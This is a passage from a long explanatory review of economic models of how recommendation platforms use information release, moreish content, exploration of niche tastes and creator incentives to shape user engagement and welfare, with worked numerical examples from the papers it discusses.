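A provider with convex value might prefer even more variation. It could give 90% of users the answer at once and make the other 10% wait 5 units, for the same average wait of 0.5. But users who didn't get the answer at once would know they would lose 10 by waiting for something worth 1, so they would leave. The constant chance of an answer is the most variable schedule that no user wants to abandon partway through.

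Marketing researchers often find an S-shaped pattern, in which people barely respond to the first few advertisements, then respond strongly, and finally tire of them. The best schedule for this pattern combines the other two. The provider releases the truth at random for a while, and anyone still waiting then hears nothing for 0.5 units, after which they are certain to be told the truth.

Some of these schedules make users less sure of themselves while they wait. Suppose a buyer starts out 80% sure that the left phone suits them. They would wait only 0.2 units on average, because they could already choose fairly well. A provider with convex value can immediately tell 60% of such buyers that the left phone is right for them. The other 40% hear nothing, conclude that the odds are even, and are then willing to wait 0.5 units on average. The average across all buyers is still 0.2, but the provider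 has concentrated the waiting on the people it has made most uncertain.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a provider that earns from both attention and the user's final choice, such as a shop with advertisements and sales commissions. Suppose the shop's product suits 30% of its customers, a right decision is worth 1 to the customer, a wrong one is worth −1, and each unit of time spent waiting subtracts 2. If the shop tells everyone the truth, 30% buy, and customers will wait up to 0.3 units for the answer. The shop can sell more by also recommending the product to people it doesn't suit, but each extra 1% of customers who buy shortens the time customers will wait by 0.01 units. If 60% buy, nobody will wait at all.

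Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a provider never needs to alternate between holding attention and selling. In some cases its best strategy is to focus on holding attention, and users leave only when they know the truth. Otherwise, it stays silent until a fixed date and then makes a single slanted recommendation that is just accurate enough to make the wait worthwhile for users.

### Promises a provider can keep

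When a fixed release date arrives, the phone buyer still thinks the odds are even and would be willing to wait another 0.5 units, so the provider would gain by postponing the answer, and then by postponing it again. A buyer who foresaw this would never start. Hébert and Zhong see a similar risk in recommendation algorithms. A platform may set out to provide reliable and wide-ranging content, but later training on user behaviour can shift the algorithm towards maximising short-term engagement instead.

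Hébert and Zhong's provider loses nothing if it can't commit to its plan, whereas a shop in Bayesian persuasion that can't commit to its rule loses all of its influence. Under dilution, a user who is still waiting has exactly the beliefs they started with. If the provider looked for the best plan from that point on, it would therefore choose the same one again.

Hébert and Zhong show that a plan is credible in this sense only if users expect exactly zero surplus at every moment while they wait. Users would leave if they expected less, and the provider would be tempted to revise the plan and take the difference if they expected more. This restricts what users can believe before the decisive signal comes. A buyer who starts at even odds must stay there. One who starts at 40% for the left phone can stay at 40% or jump to 60%, which is equally uncertain, but can't spend any time in between.

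Gradual, qualified information is not credible in Hébert and Zhong's model. A user choosing between phones who leans towards one and expects no surplus will wait only for news that could change their mind. Hébert and Zhong suggest that this is why platforms offer articles with extreme or sensational claims, which change a reader's beliefs a lot or not at all. The comparison is only partial, because large changes in belief in the model always come from accurate information, while a sensational headline may be unfounded.

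Koh and Sanguanmoo reach the same conclusion about commitment in a model without the capacity limit, where the provider can keep to a fixed date by releasing information gradually. In their example, a user starts with a belief of 1/3 and learns the truth after three periods. The provider moves the belief to 2/9 or 7/9 after one period and to 1/9 or 8/9 after two, rather than staying silent until the third. At each step the user is more certain, so the rest of the truth is worth less to them. They will wait only for the time that remains, and would leave if the provider tried to postpone the final answer.

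The method works because a provider can't take information back once the user has it. In the phone example, the buyer would need to be 75% sure with 0.25 units to go and 90% sure with 0.1 units to go. The two models differ on gradual release because only Hébert and Zhong's limits how fast users can absorb information. Koh and Sanguanmoo's users could absorb it at once and wait only because the provider makes them. In both models, users who are still waiting must be indifferent between staying and leaving.

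These results still require some commitment from the provider. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's version, the provider sets the odds of an answer for the next period, and the user sees those odds before deciding whether to stay. The provider can't withhold an answer once it has come up. If it could do so unnoticed, it always would, because each delay would keep the phone buyer for another 0.5 units on average. A platform whose users can't check the odds would need a reputation, or something else at stake, to make it keep to them.

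Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the credible plans also suit people who watch for the suspense, like a sports fan who turns off the television once one team is too far ahead to lose. When value is concave, the provider supplies suspense in equal amounts until a fixed end. When value is convex, the outcome could arrive at any moment, and the viewer becomes more uncertain the longer it takes to arrive.

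### Who is more patient

So far, each unit of waiting has reduced the user's payoff by a fixed amount. Saeedi and colleagues assume instead that users discount the future, so each minute of delay reduces the value of a good decision by a fixed percentage. The provider may also discount future engagement, and its best schedule then depends on which side is more patient.

In a simple version of their model, an informed decision is worth twice as much as an uninformed one. Suppose the user discounts by 1% per minute and the provider cares only about total minutes. If the provider promises the truth at a fixed time, the user will wait up to about 69 minutes, when the informed decision has lost half its value. If the truth arrives at random, the user will accept an average wait of up to 100 minutes. Each extra minute of waiting reduces the decision's value by less than the minute before, so the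 user prefers a mix of short and long waits to a certain wait with the same average, which lets the provider keep the user watching longer.

An impatient provider prefers the fixed time because the long waits in the random schedule come too late to be worth much. If it discounts by 2% per minute, it values the fixed wait at 37.5 minutes of immediate engagement and the random wait at 33.3. When the provider and the user discount at the same rate, the two schedules are equally good.

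Saeedi and colleagues connect this to web design. They liken the fixed date of an impatient provider to sites that make readers scroll past many advertisements to reach what they came for. They associate a patient provider with sites that put something useful at the top and save another piece of information for the end. They offer this as an interpretation and do not test it. They also point out that, with discounting, the provider's ability to commit often matters, so the finding that commitment is worth nothing depends on how users experience delay.

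### Telling users what they expect to hear

When the provider and user knowingly disagree about the odds, the provider often starts with news that confirms what the user already believes. Saeedi and colleagues call this "catering to the bias". Suppose the user is 80% sure that the left phone suits them better, while the provider thinks the odds are even. The provider could promise to confirm soon that the left phone is better, if it is. The user would wait for this news because they see an 80% chance of getting it, while the provider sees only a 50% chance of having to give it and losing the user. Promising to reveal that the right phone is better would carry the same risk for the provider, but the user would wait less because they see only a 20% chance of hearing that news.

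If the user is more patient than the provider, the provider always caters to the user's bias. It may say nothing at first. It then confirms the left phone to some of the users for whom that phone is better, at a rising rate. Users for whom the right phone is better hear nothing until the end, so the people whose first guess was wrong wait the longest. If the two sides disagree strongly enough, the confirmations start immediately.

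A more patient provider caters to the user's bias if the disagreement is large enough. Users who hear nothing gradually become less sure of the left phone. Eventually the provider usually starts to release both kinds of news at the same rate, and the beliefs of users still waiting stop changing. With extreme disagreement, the provider may never make this switch and may only ever confirm the left phone. Users who were wrong then find out only because no confirmation arrives.

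The same mathematics describes a user with unusual beliefs and a user who agrees with the provider on the odds but enjoys confirmation more than correction, so the model can't be used to tell them apart.

As evidence, Saeedi and colleagues cite a large field experiment on Facebook by Levy (2021), which offered participants subscriptions to news outlets with randomly assigned political leanings. Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show participants posts from outlets they disagreed with, even when they had subscribed to them. A provider that catered to bias would produce this result, but so would a ranking formula that merely predicted that people click less on posts they disagree with, even if the provider had no plan for how long to keep them waiting.

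## Users who consume what they do not want

In the models so far, users lose out because the provider pursues their attention for its own purposes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that users would still lose out even if the provider wanted only to please them. A provider can see what people watched but not whether they are glad they watched it. It assumes that they wanted what they watched, which economists call the revealed-preference assumption. The assumption fails when people do things they would rather not do.

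Kleinberg and colleagues compare the provider to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host kindly refills it, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling might have been right if the bowl had held salad, but the empty bowl would have looked the same.

### Two selves and one feed

In their model, a user views items one after another. The user has a reflective self, who thinks ahead, and an impulsive self, who reacts only to the item on the screen. The user's welfare, or utility, is what the reflective self gains.

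Each item is worth *v* to the reflective self as long as that self is interested. After each item, it stays interested with probability *q*. Otherwise it loses interest for the rest of the session, and further items are worth nothing to it. Viewing an item also takes time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere.

Each item has a probability *p* of appealing to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness", after the quality that makes people reach for one more chip. If the item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue.

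A session therefore has two parts. While the reflective self is interested, both selves are happy to continue, and the user views 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, gaining *v* − *W* from each. Once that interest ends, the user would like to leave but can't until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs the user *W*. Adding the two parts gives:

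Expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it knows about the impulsive self. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away.

Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 2 and *q* is 0.8. The user then wants 5 items on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish.

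| *p* | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | – | User quits | 0 |

A well-meaning provider that tried these changes one by one would see sessions double in length and might conclude that users liked the feed twice as much. One more change of the same kind would make the users leave. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among a platform's heaviest users. They prove that when only *p* varies, the value that produces the longest sessions always leaves users with exactly zero utility.

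Hébert and Zhong's rational users also gain nothing overall, but they always have good reason to stay. In the two-selves model, a user at *p* = 5/6 spends on average half of a ten-item session wishing they had left.

Being able to stay away protects users only if they can predict how a visit will go. Someone who thinks *p* is 0.8 when it is 0.9 expects to gain 1 but loses 4. Users may also start a visit without deciding to, as when a friend sends them a video from the platform and the reflective self has no chance to refuse.

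### What session length can't show

A ten-item session can be very good for the user or worthless. If *p* starts at 0 and *q* at 0.8, the average session length is 5. When the provider raises *q* to 0.9 by finding content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer, average session length rises to 10, and utility rises from 5 to 10 as well. If the provider instead raises *p* to 5/6, average session length also rises to 10, but utility falls to 0. The value of each item, *v*, does not affect session length as long as it is high enough for the user to visit.

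Collecting more data on session length wouldn't solve the problem, because swapping *p* and *q* leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. If each item is worth 3, a feed with *q* at 0.8 and *p* at 0.5 gives sessions of 6 items on average and a utility of 9. With *q* at 0.5 and *p* at 0.8, session lengths have the same distribution, but utility is 0. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed on the user's behalf would face the same difficulty if it could observe only behaviour.

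Engagement is still a good guide to user welfare for some kinds of content. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no item is very moreish and all items have about the same value, the most engaging feed is close to the best one for the user. For example, suppose that an item's moreishness, *p*, never exceeds 0.05, every item's value is between 1.95 and 2.05, and users view 5 items in the feed that is best for them. Showing them the most engaging feed instead lowers their utility by at most about 0.6, from about 5.

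More moreish content can also be more valuable. Suppose that *v* rises with *p*, from 2 when *p* is 0 towards 3 as *p* approaches 1. With *W* and *q* as before, utility first rises from 5 to about 6.5, when *p* is 0.55 and sessions last about 6 items. Engagement and welfare rise together up to this point. Beyond it, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls, reaching 0 when *p* is about 0.9 and sessions last 14.5 items. A provider that found early on that higher engagement was good for its users would therefore be wrong to keep assuming so.

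Engagement can be a misleading measure of welfare even for a user with no impulsive self, because content can hold the user's interest for longer but be worth less per item. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos when a short series would have been enough. If *p* is 0, two videos worth 4 each give a utility of 6, while five worth 2 each give 5.

To tell these cases apart, the provider needs other evidence. It could count visitors as well as minutes, since longer sessions among fewer visitors suggest that the content is becoming more moreish. It could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the example with *p* at 0.8, they would say 5 items, although they viewed 9. But the provider shouldn't simply minimise this difference, because it is zero for anyone who never visits.

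Surveys can mislead as well. In the example, users get more out of longer sessions than shorter ones whenever *p* is below 0.8, since a long session usually means that the reflective self stayed interested. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 still lowers average utility from 5 to 4, so a provider that saw this pattern in a survey might wrongly conclude that longer sessions are good for people. Comparing users' satisfaction before and after a change to the feed is more informative.

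Reminders to take a break are another test. If many users leave as soon as they reach one, they were probably staying on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as an item that has little value, doesn't appeal to the impulsive self and doesn't use up the reflective self's interest. Suppose that one item in ten becomes a break with no value. When *p* is 0.8, this shortens the average session from 9 items to about 8 and raises utility from 1 to 1.9. When *p* is 0, it lowers utility from 5 to 4.4, because it interrupts people who wanted to be there.

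### Enrichment and temptation

The two-selves model is about how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, ask which items they choose. Each item has an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. Both differ from one user to another. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

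λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the λ in Hébert and Zhong's model. A low λ means temptation drives most choices. Welfare in this model is the total enrichment from whatever the user does, on the platform or elsewhere.

Recommending only the most enriching items may not help, because users may not get around to them. One of the paper's authors once ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The author finally watched the film on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

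The result of a recommendation therefore depends on what else the user could be doing. Suppose λ is 0.25. On one evening, the user's alternative is scrolling through bad news, which has an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 6, so its choice score is 4.75. On another evening, the alternative is studying for an exam, which has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 3, so its choice score is 4.25. The table shows what the user does if the provider recommends a single item.

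| Recommendation | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | If the alternative is scrolling | If the alternative is studying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour epic | 10 | 0 | 2.50 | Scrolls, gets 1 | Studies, gets 8 |
| Science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | Watches, gets 6 | Watches, gets 6 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | Watches, gets 2 | Watches, gets 2 |

On the first evening, the provider should recommend the science show, which is tempting enough to compete with scrolling. On the second, it should recommend the epic, or nothing, so that the student goes back to studying. A provider that earns from viewing would lose money by doing this, even though it is best for the student.

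Extra recommendations can also do harm. If the provider adds cat videos to the science show, the user picks the cat videos and gets 2 instead of 6. A user who always chose what was best for them would ignore the addition. Kleinberg and colleagues find a similar effect when a site offers several videos to choose from. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of catching the impulsive self, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will. A longer menu therefore gives the reflective self better options but makes it less likely that the reflective self will do the choosing. In their calculations, the menu that maximises engagement tends to be longer than the one that is best for the user, though they also construct an exception.

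Anwar and colleagues prove that the provider does best to recommend, each time, the item with the highest expected enrichment, taking into account what the user might do instead. It doesn't need to plan further ahead. The proof assumes that the provider knows everything except which alternative the user has at that moment. In practice, the provider would have to estimate enrichment and temptation from data. Anwar and colleagues assume that people think harder when they rate an item than when they pick one, so an item that people often choose but rate poorly is probably tempting and not very enriching. The provider would also need to ask users how worthwhile their time away from the platform is.

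In simulations with 1,000 artificial users and 250 items, this rule did better than recommending by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. When the alternatives off the platform were more tempting and less enriching than the items on it, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by enrichment, because it kept users away from those alternatives.

The rule also performed better in a test based on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. MovieLens doesn't record which films people turned down, so Anwar and colleagues simulated those choices, and they assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. The tests show that the rule helps people who behave as the model assumes, but not how many real viewers behave that way. The model also suits Netflix and YouTube better than X or Instagram, where seeing a post and consuming it are almost the same.

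### How much foresight it takes to steer a feed

Users might try to train the algorithm by rejecting recommendations they don't want more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead they would have to think. In the paper's model, a user's reflective self decides whether to accept each recommendation, and the impulsive self decides how long to stay with it. The algorithm learns from what users accept and favours whatever keeps them longest.

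In one of Shirali's examples, someone at work wants calm music but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Once the singer comes on, they keep listening for a long time, so the app gets more engagement by playing the singer. The listener can refuse, which reveals what they are looking for, but refusing means giving up songs they enjoy more than silence.

Suppose that each recommendation of calm music is worth 10 to this listener and each recommendation of the singer is worth 8. If they always accept the singer, they get 8 every time. If they refuse once and the app then switches to calm music, they get 0 and then 10 every time after that. Over five recommendations, both approaches give them 40, so refusing pays only if they look more than five recommendations ahead. In general, the horizon they need is

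*r*(calm) / (*r*(calm) − *r*(singer))

where *r* is the value of each kind of music to the listener.

Users have to look furthest ahead when the tempting content is almost as good as what they want. If the singer is worth 9.5, the listener has to look more than 20 recommendations ahead. Someone who values each recommendation 10% less than the one before has an effective horizon of 10, so they would steer the app in the first case but give in when the singer is worth 9.5. They lose only 0.5 each time they give in, but after 100 recommendations they are 40 worse off than if they had refused once at the start. Shirali describes such users as aligned to the algorithm's objective, even though they had hoped to align the algorithm to their own.

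Other users' tastes also matter, because the app starts from what it knows about its users as a whole. If enough of them want calm music at work and often turn down the singer, the app will play calm music from the start, and even short-sighted users will benefit. The horizon above applies when most other users' choices lead the app to play the singer.

A button for showing disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If pressing it lowers the listener's utility by 0.5, and they stay with the singer twice as long as with calm music, the button shortens the horizon they need from 5 recommendations to 3.25. They can make their wishes clear while still accepting the singer about half the time, so they give up less enjoyment while the app learns.

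These results assume that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm can predict how each group of users behaves. The model also assumes that the reflective self alone decides whether to accept. If temptation affects that decision too, as in Anwar and colleagues' model, steering will be harder than calculated here.

### Which self counts

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences. The formula for session length holds for any user who behaves as described, but the finding that users are worse off depends on this value judgement. If each item viewed on impulse gives the user enjoyment worth 0.5, and this counts towards their welfare, then welfare in the example with *p* at 0.8 is 3 instead of 1. If the enjoyment is worth 1, the extra items do no harm.

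Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise this kind of judgement throughout behavioural economics. They argue that economists often picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a flawed psychological shell and try to work out what that agent would want. One of their examples is an experiment in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same. Being hungry today is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, so the choices look inconsistent. But the inconsistency doesn't show whether the mistake was choosing the Mars bar or the apple.

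Even perfect reasoning might not reveal what a person really wants. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then give him unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. He now knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit is, but there may be no correct way to weigh one against the other. If there isn't, he makes no error by still taking whatever is in front, and he has no hidden preference to discover. The same could be true of someone choosing between a comedy and a documentary.

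Some economists defend the idea of a rational inner self with psychological theories that divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. Infante and colleagues reply that the slow system evolved later and seems mainly to support the fast one, so there is little reason to expect it to have a complete set of preferences of its own. Kleinberg and colleagues use the names of the two systems but say they don't rely on the underlying psychology. The criticism therefore affects their standard of welfare more than their account of behaviour.

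Infante and colleagues accept that a model with two selves may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail. Some people similarly set limits on their phone use and then break them, and researchers have tried to measure how common this is. The model is much less convincing for someone who watches one more video than they planned and doesn't mind.

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, offers a reason to side with the reflective self even if it isn't perfectly rational. Brown draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished between what people want and what they want to want. Someone may want to keep scrolling and also wish they didn't want to. On this view, people are true to themselves when they act on the desires they endorse, and a feed that learns mainly from clicks and viewing time often makes this harder.

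Brown also accepts that people form some of these deeper desires in response to others. In one example, a lawyer works out that she wants to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself practising law. Recommendations can prompt the same kind of question. When they do, a provider that tries to serve the reflective self will also influence what that self wants.

Anwar and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by arguing that every recommender has to serve either a user's impulsive self or their reflective self. Ranking by clicks isn't neutral, because it serves the impulsive self. They say their own system imposes no moral standard beyond what users want, and they suggest letting new users choose between it and one built for engagement. They expect everyone would choose theirs, because the reflective self would be making the choice.

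Asking users is better than guessing on their behalf, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Under this proposal, users' reflective preferences prevail because the provider asks at the start, before temptation has had any effect. But the workers in the snack experiment also chose in advance, and their choices still depended on the time of day.

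## Engagement as an incomplete measure of value

The users in the previous section sometimes click on things they would rather avoid. A provider that relies on clicks can also fail users who always choose what is best for them. Their clicks show that an item was better than whatever else they could have done at that moment, but not how much better. A mildly funny clip and a lecture that leads someone to a new career each count as one view.

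### What a click leaves out

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, study a provider that recommends two items in each round. The user picks the item that is worth more to them, or picks neither and does something else. Engagement counts the rounds in which the user picks an item. Welfare, which they call utility, is the value to the user of whatever they choose, on the platform or off it. Both totals give later rounds less weight, using a discount factor δ (delta) between 0 and 1:

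Engagement = Σ δᵗ × Pr(the user picks a recommended item in round *t*)

Utility = Σ δᵗ × E[value of the user's choice in round *t*]

A provider with a δ of 0 cares only about the current round. With a δ of 0.99, all the rounds together count for as much as 100 immediate ones.

Each option has a usual value, which is 0 for doing something else and *V*₁ and *V*₂ for the two items. The actual values vary randomly around these from round to round. Under a standard assumption about this variation (that it follows a Gumbel distribution), the results for a single round are:

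Chance of engagement = (exp *V*₁ + exp *V*₂) / (1 + exp *V*₁ + exp *V*₂)

Expected utility = ln(1 + exp *V*₁ + exp *V*₂)

For a single user whose tastes the provider knows, the pair of items most likely to get a click is also the best pair for that user, because expected utility rises with the chance of engagement. But engagement and expected utility can rank improvements differently. Raising the chance of a click from 50% to 60% adds 0.22 to expected utility, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.30. A provider that counts clicks would much prefer the first improvement. It therefore makes mistakes when weighing a small gain for many users against a large gain for a few.

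### Why the provider never tries the niche

In the model, popular items have the same usual value for everyone. Niche items are worth (1 − *p*)/*p* to a small share *p* of users and −1 to everyone else, so their average value is zero. The provider doesn't know which users love niche items and can only find out by recommending them.

Suppose every user values popular items at 1, and one user in 1,000 values niche items at 999 while the rest dislike them. If the provider recommends two popular items, each user picks one of them 84.5% of the time. Replacing one of the two with a niche item lowers the chance of engagement to 75.5% for the users who dislike it. The user who loves it now picks it practically every time, but their chance of engagement rises by only 15.5 percentage points because it was already 84.5%. The provider would gain no more engagement from this user if they valued the item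 at a million.

Besbes and colleagues prove that, for any given discount factor, a provider that maximises engagement recommends only popular items if *p* is small enough. They compare this with a policy that starts every user on one popular item and one niche item. The policy keeps this mixed pair as long as the user's choices suggest they are at least as likely to love the niche as at the start, and otherwise switches to two popular items. When *p* is tiny, a single round without a niche pick triggers the switch, so users who dislike the niche see the mixed pair for only about 1.1 rounds on average.

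The table compares the exploring policy with recommending only popular items, when popular items are worth 1 and *p* is close to zero.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient provider loses little engagement overall by exploring, since the loss comes at the start and it then has many rounds to use what it has learned. But patience alone doesn't make it explore. At a discount factor of 0.99, a provider that maximises only engagement will still deprive its users of about a third of the utility they could have had, to gain 0.12% more engagement.

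This holds only for tastes that are rare enough. With the numbers above and a discount factor of 0.99, the exploring policy gets more engagement than the popular-only one when at least about one user in 160 loves the niche. At 0.999, one in 1,600 is enough. More patient providers therefore have their own reason to cater to less common tastes, but some tastes will always be too rare to give them that reason.

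### How much rests on a few very happy users

The 53% gain is an average, and all of it comes from users who love the niche. At a discount factor of 0.99, everyone else loses about 0.3% of their utility because of the experiment. The average stays high as *p* shrinks only because rarer tastes are proportionally stronger in the model. If one user in 1,000 valued niche items at 10 instead of 999, exploring would raise average utility by only about 0.2%. The result would be more persuasive if every user loved some niche, but the provider would then have to try many niches on each user, and the model has only one.

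The small loss in engagement from exploring also depends on having two slots, so that a popular item is always available as well. In an app that shows one video at a time, showing a niche item for one round would cut engagement from 73% to 27% for a user who dislikes it, about five times the loss with two slots.

In simulations, Besbes and colleagues relax some of the other assumptions. The provider no longer knows how much anyone values either type of item, and the value of the niche varies smoothly across users. Under a simpler policy, the provider recommends mixed pairs for a fixed number of rounds and then gives each user whichever type they picked more often. When only a few users value the niche highly, this policy still raises utility a great deal and reduces engagement very little for a patient provider. Besbes and colleagues still assume that users have stable tastes, don't tire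 of one kind of content, and always pick what is best for them.

### Creators follow the metric

So far the provider has chosen from a fixed stock of items. On most platforms, creators decide what to make, and they invest in whatever the ranking rewards. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who can put effort into quality, which users like, or into clickbait, which they don't. Clickbait here means any trick that raises engagement at the user's expense, such as a sensational headline, an offensive remark or the "moreish" content of Kleinberg and colleagues. In the simplest version:

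User welfare = quality − clickbait / tolerance + baseline

Engagement = quality + clickbait

Creator's cost = quality + γ × clickbait

Tolerance measures how little the user minds clickbait. The baseline is what an item is worth to the user if its creator makes no effort. The cost of clickbait, γ (gamma), is between 0 and 1, so raising engagement through clickbait always costs the creator less than raising it through quality. A user rejects any item worth less than zero to them, since zero is what they would get elsewhere. The platform shows the user the item with the highest engagement among those they would accept, and its creator earns 1.

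Suppose there are two creators, all users have a tolerance of 1 and a baseline of 1, and adding clickbait takes no effort. Each creator adds clickbait until users are barely willing to accept the item. Adding more then requires improving quality too, because users tolerate more clickbait in better content. The creators vary their effort unpredictably, since a rival could narrowly outdo any fixed level. The table shows the average results for the item users see under three ranking rules.

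| Ranking rule | Cost of clickbait (γ) | Quality | Clickbait | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| At random | 0 or 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0 or 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Users do better when the platform picks items at random than when it ranks them by engagement. Random picks give creators no reason to put effort into either quality or clickbait, so users get the baseline of 1. Ranking by engagement leads creators to produce better content, but their clickbait cancels the benefit to users.

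Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement-based ranking is always worse for users than random picks when all users are alike and the baseline is positive. If the baseline is zero or negative, users get nothing under either rule. When users differ in tolerance, either rule can be better. In examples with two kinds of user, engagement-based ranking does better than random picks if their tolerances are fairly close and worse if they are far apart.

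When clickbait takes more effort to produce, the average quality of what users see falls, from 0.67 to 0.14 in the table, because creators have to put more of their effort into clickbait to compete. Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as Twitter did in 2023, since creators would no longer have to work out how to game them. In this example, however, users don't benefit from the higher quality. Their welfare is 0 when clickbait takes no effort and 0.08 when it takes some.

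Ranking by engagement can even reduce engagement. If users' tolerances vary widely enough, each creator targets one narrow group and has little reason to invest in quality. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case in which ranking by quality gets more engagement than ranking by engagement. This can't happen when all users are alike.

The model predicts that high-quality content will often contain clickbait too. Immorlica and colleagues look for this pattern in data from 1,730 Twitter users who rated how angry each tweet's author seemed in a sample from their feeds. Angrier tweets had more likes, but the correlation was weak, at 0.13 in the algorithmic feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are a doubtful measure of quality because they are also a form of engagement. The same correlation would appear if people simply liked angry tweets more.

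The model probably understates the harm from misleading clickbait. It assumes that users can tell in advance whether an item is worth their time, so their net benefit never falls below zero. But someone who clicks on a false headline discovers only afterwards that the item wasn't worth their time.

Creators may also exploit a platform's mistakes about its users. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) models a platform that estimates each user's tastes from noisy data and rewards creators for matching those estimates. Users benefit only from content that matches their real tastes. If the platform wrongly estimates that someone loves cooking videos, creators have a reason to make more of them for that person.

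### Inferring value from several signals

Ranking by quality does best in the table, but platforms can't observe quality directly. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat whether a user values an item as a hidden yes-or-no fact. They propose estimating its probability from many kinds of behaviour together, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. The method needs an anchor, which is one signal whose relationship to value is assumed. They tested it on Twitter notifications, using the "See less often" button as the anchor and assuming that users never press it on a notification they value.

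The anchor works because people press the button less often on some groups of notifications than on others. Suppose users press it on 4% of all the notifications they don't value, but on only 1% of those they replied to. Then they didn't value a quarter of the notifications they replied to, so there is a 75% chance that a user valued a notification if they replied to it.

This calculation goes wrong if a behaviour makes people more likely to press the button. Users often click on a notification to find out what it is about and only then decide that they want fewer like it. Suppose that clicking raises the press rate on notifications they don't value from 4% to 8%, and that users press the button on 3% of those they clicked. The simple calculation gives a 25% chance that a user valued a notification they clicked, while the correct one gives 62.5%. When Milli and colleagues ignored the link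 between clicking and the button in the real data, they estimated this probability at 0.32, which would make clicking a sign that the user did not value the notification. When they included the link, the estimate was 0.65.

A Bayesian network represents the links between behaviours as a diagram of which depend on which. The method requires that the button always carries some information about value, that no other behaviour depends on it, and that a press means the same thing whether or not the user clicked first. The full model put the probability of value at 0.77 when the user watched a video, 0.93 when they replied and 0.95 when they stayed on a tweet for more than 12 seconds. It also captured combinations that a fixed set of weights would miss. A long session in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had opened the notification from their phone's home screen (0.91), but weaker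 evidence if they were already in the app when they clicked on it (0.64).

These probabilities are more useful for ranking behaviours than as literal estimates, because Milli and colleagues assumed that users value half of all notifications. They estimated how often people click on notifications they value by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, assuming that users valued none of the random ones. They warn that if the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, the extra clicks on its choices might not reflect extra value. They checked that the results looked sensible, but did not test whether users were better off when Twitter used them for ranking.

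The method also can't solve the problem of niche items. As Besbes and colleagues point out, it estimates whether a user values an item, not how much. An item that one user in 1,000 loves would still rank far below one that nearly everybody quite likes.

### Recent versions at YouTube, Kuaishou and Meta

Several video platforms have since built systems on the same idea. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes one for YouTube Shorts. It first predicts how a user would behave from the video's length, the user's habits and the current session, without considering whether the video suits them. It then explains the differences between predicted and actual behaviour with three hidden factors: how much the user watches, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative. The ranking score leaves out how actively they respond, since a strong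 reaction may be hostile. In a 14-day trial, the system raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%, although Chang and colleagues don't explain how YouTube measures enjoyment.

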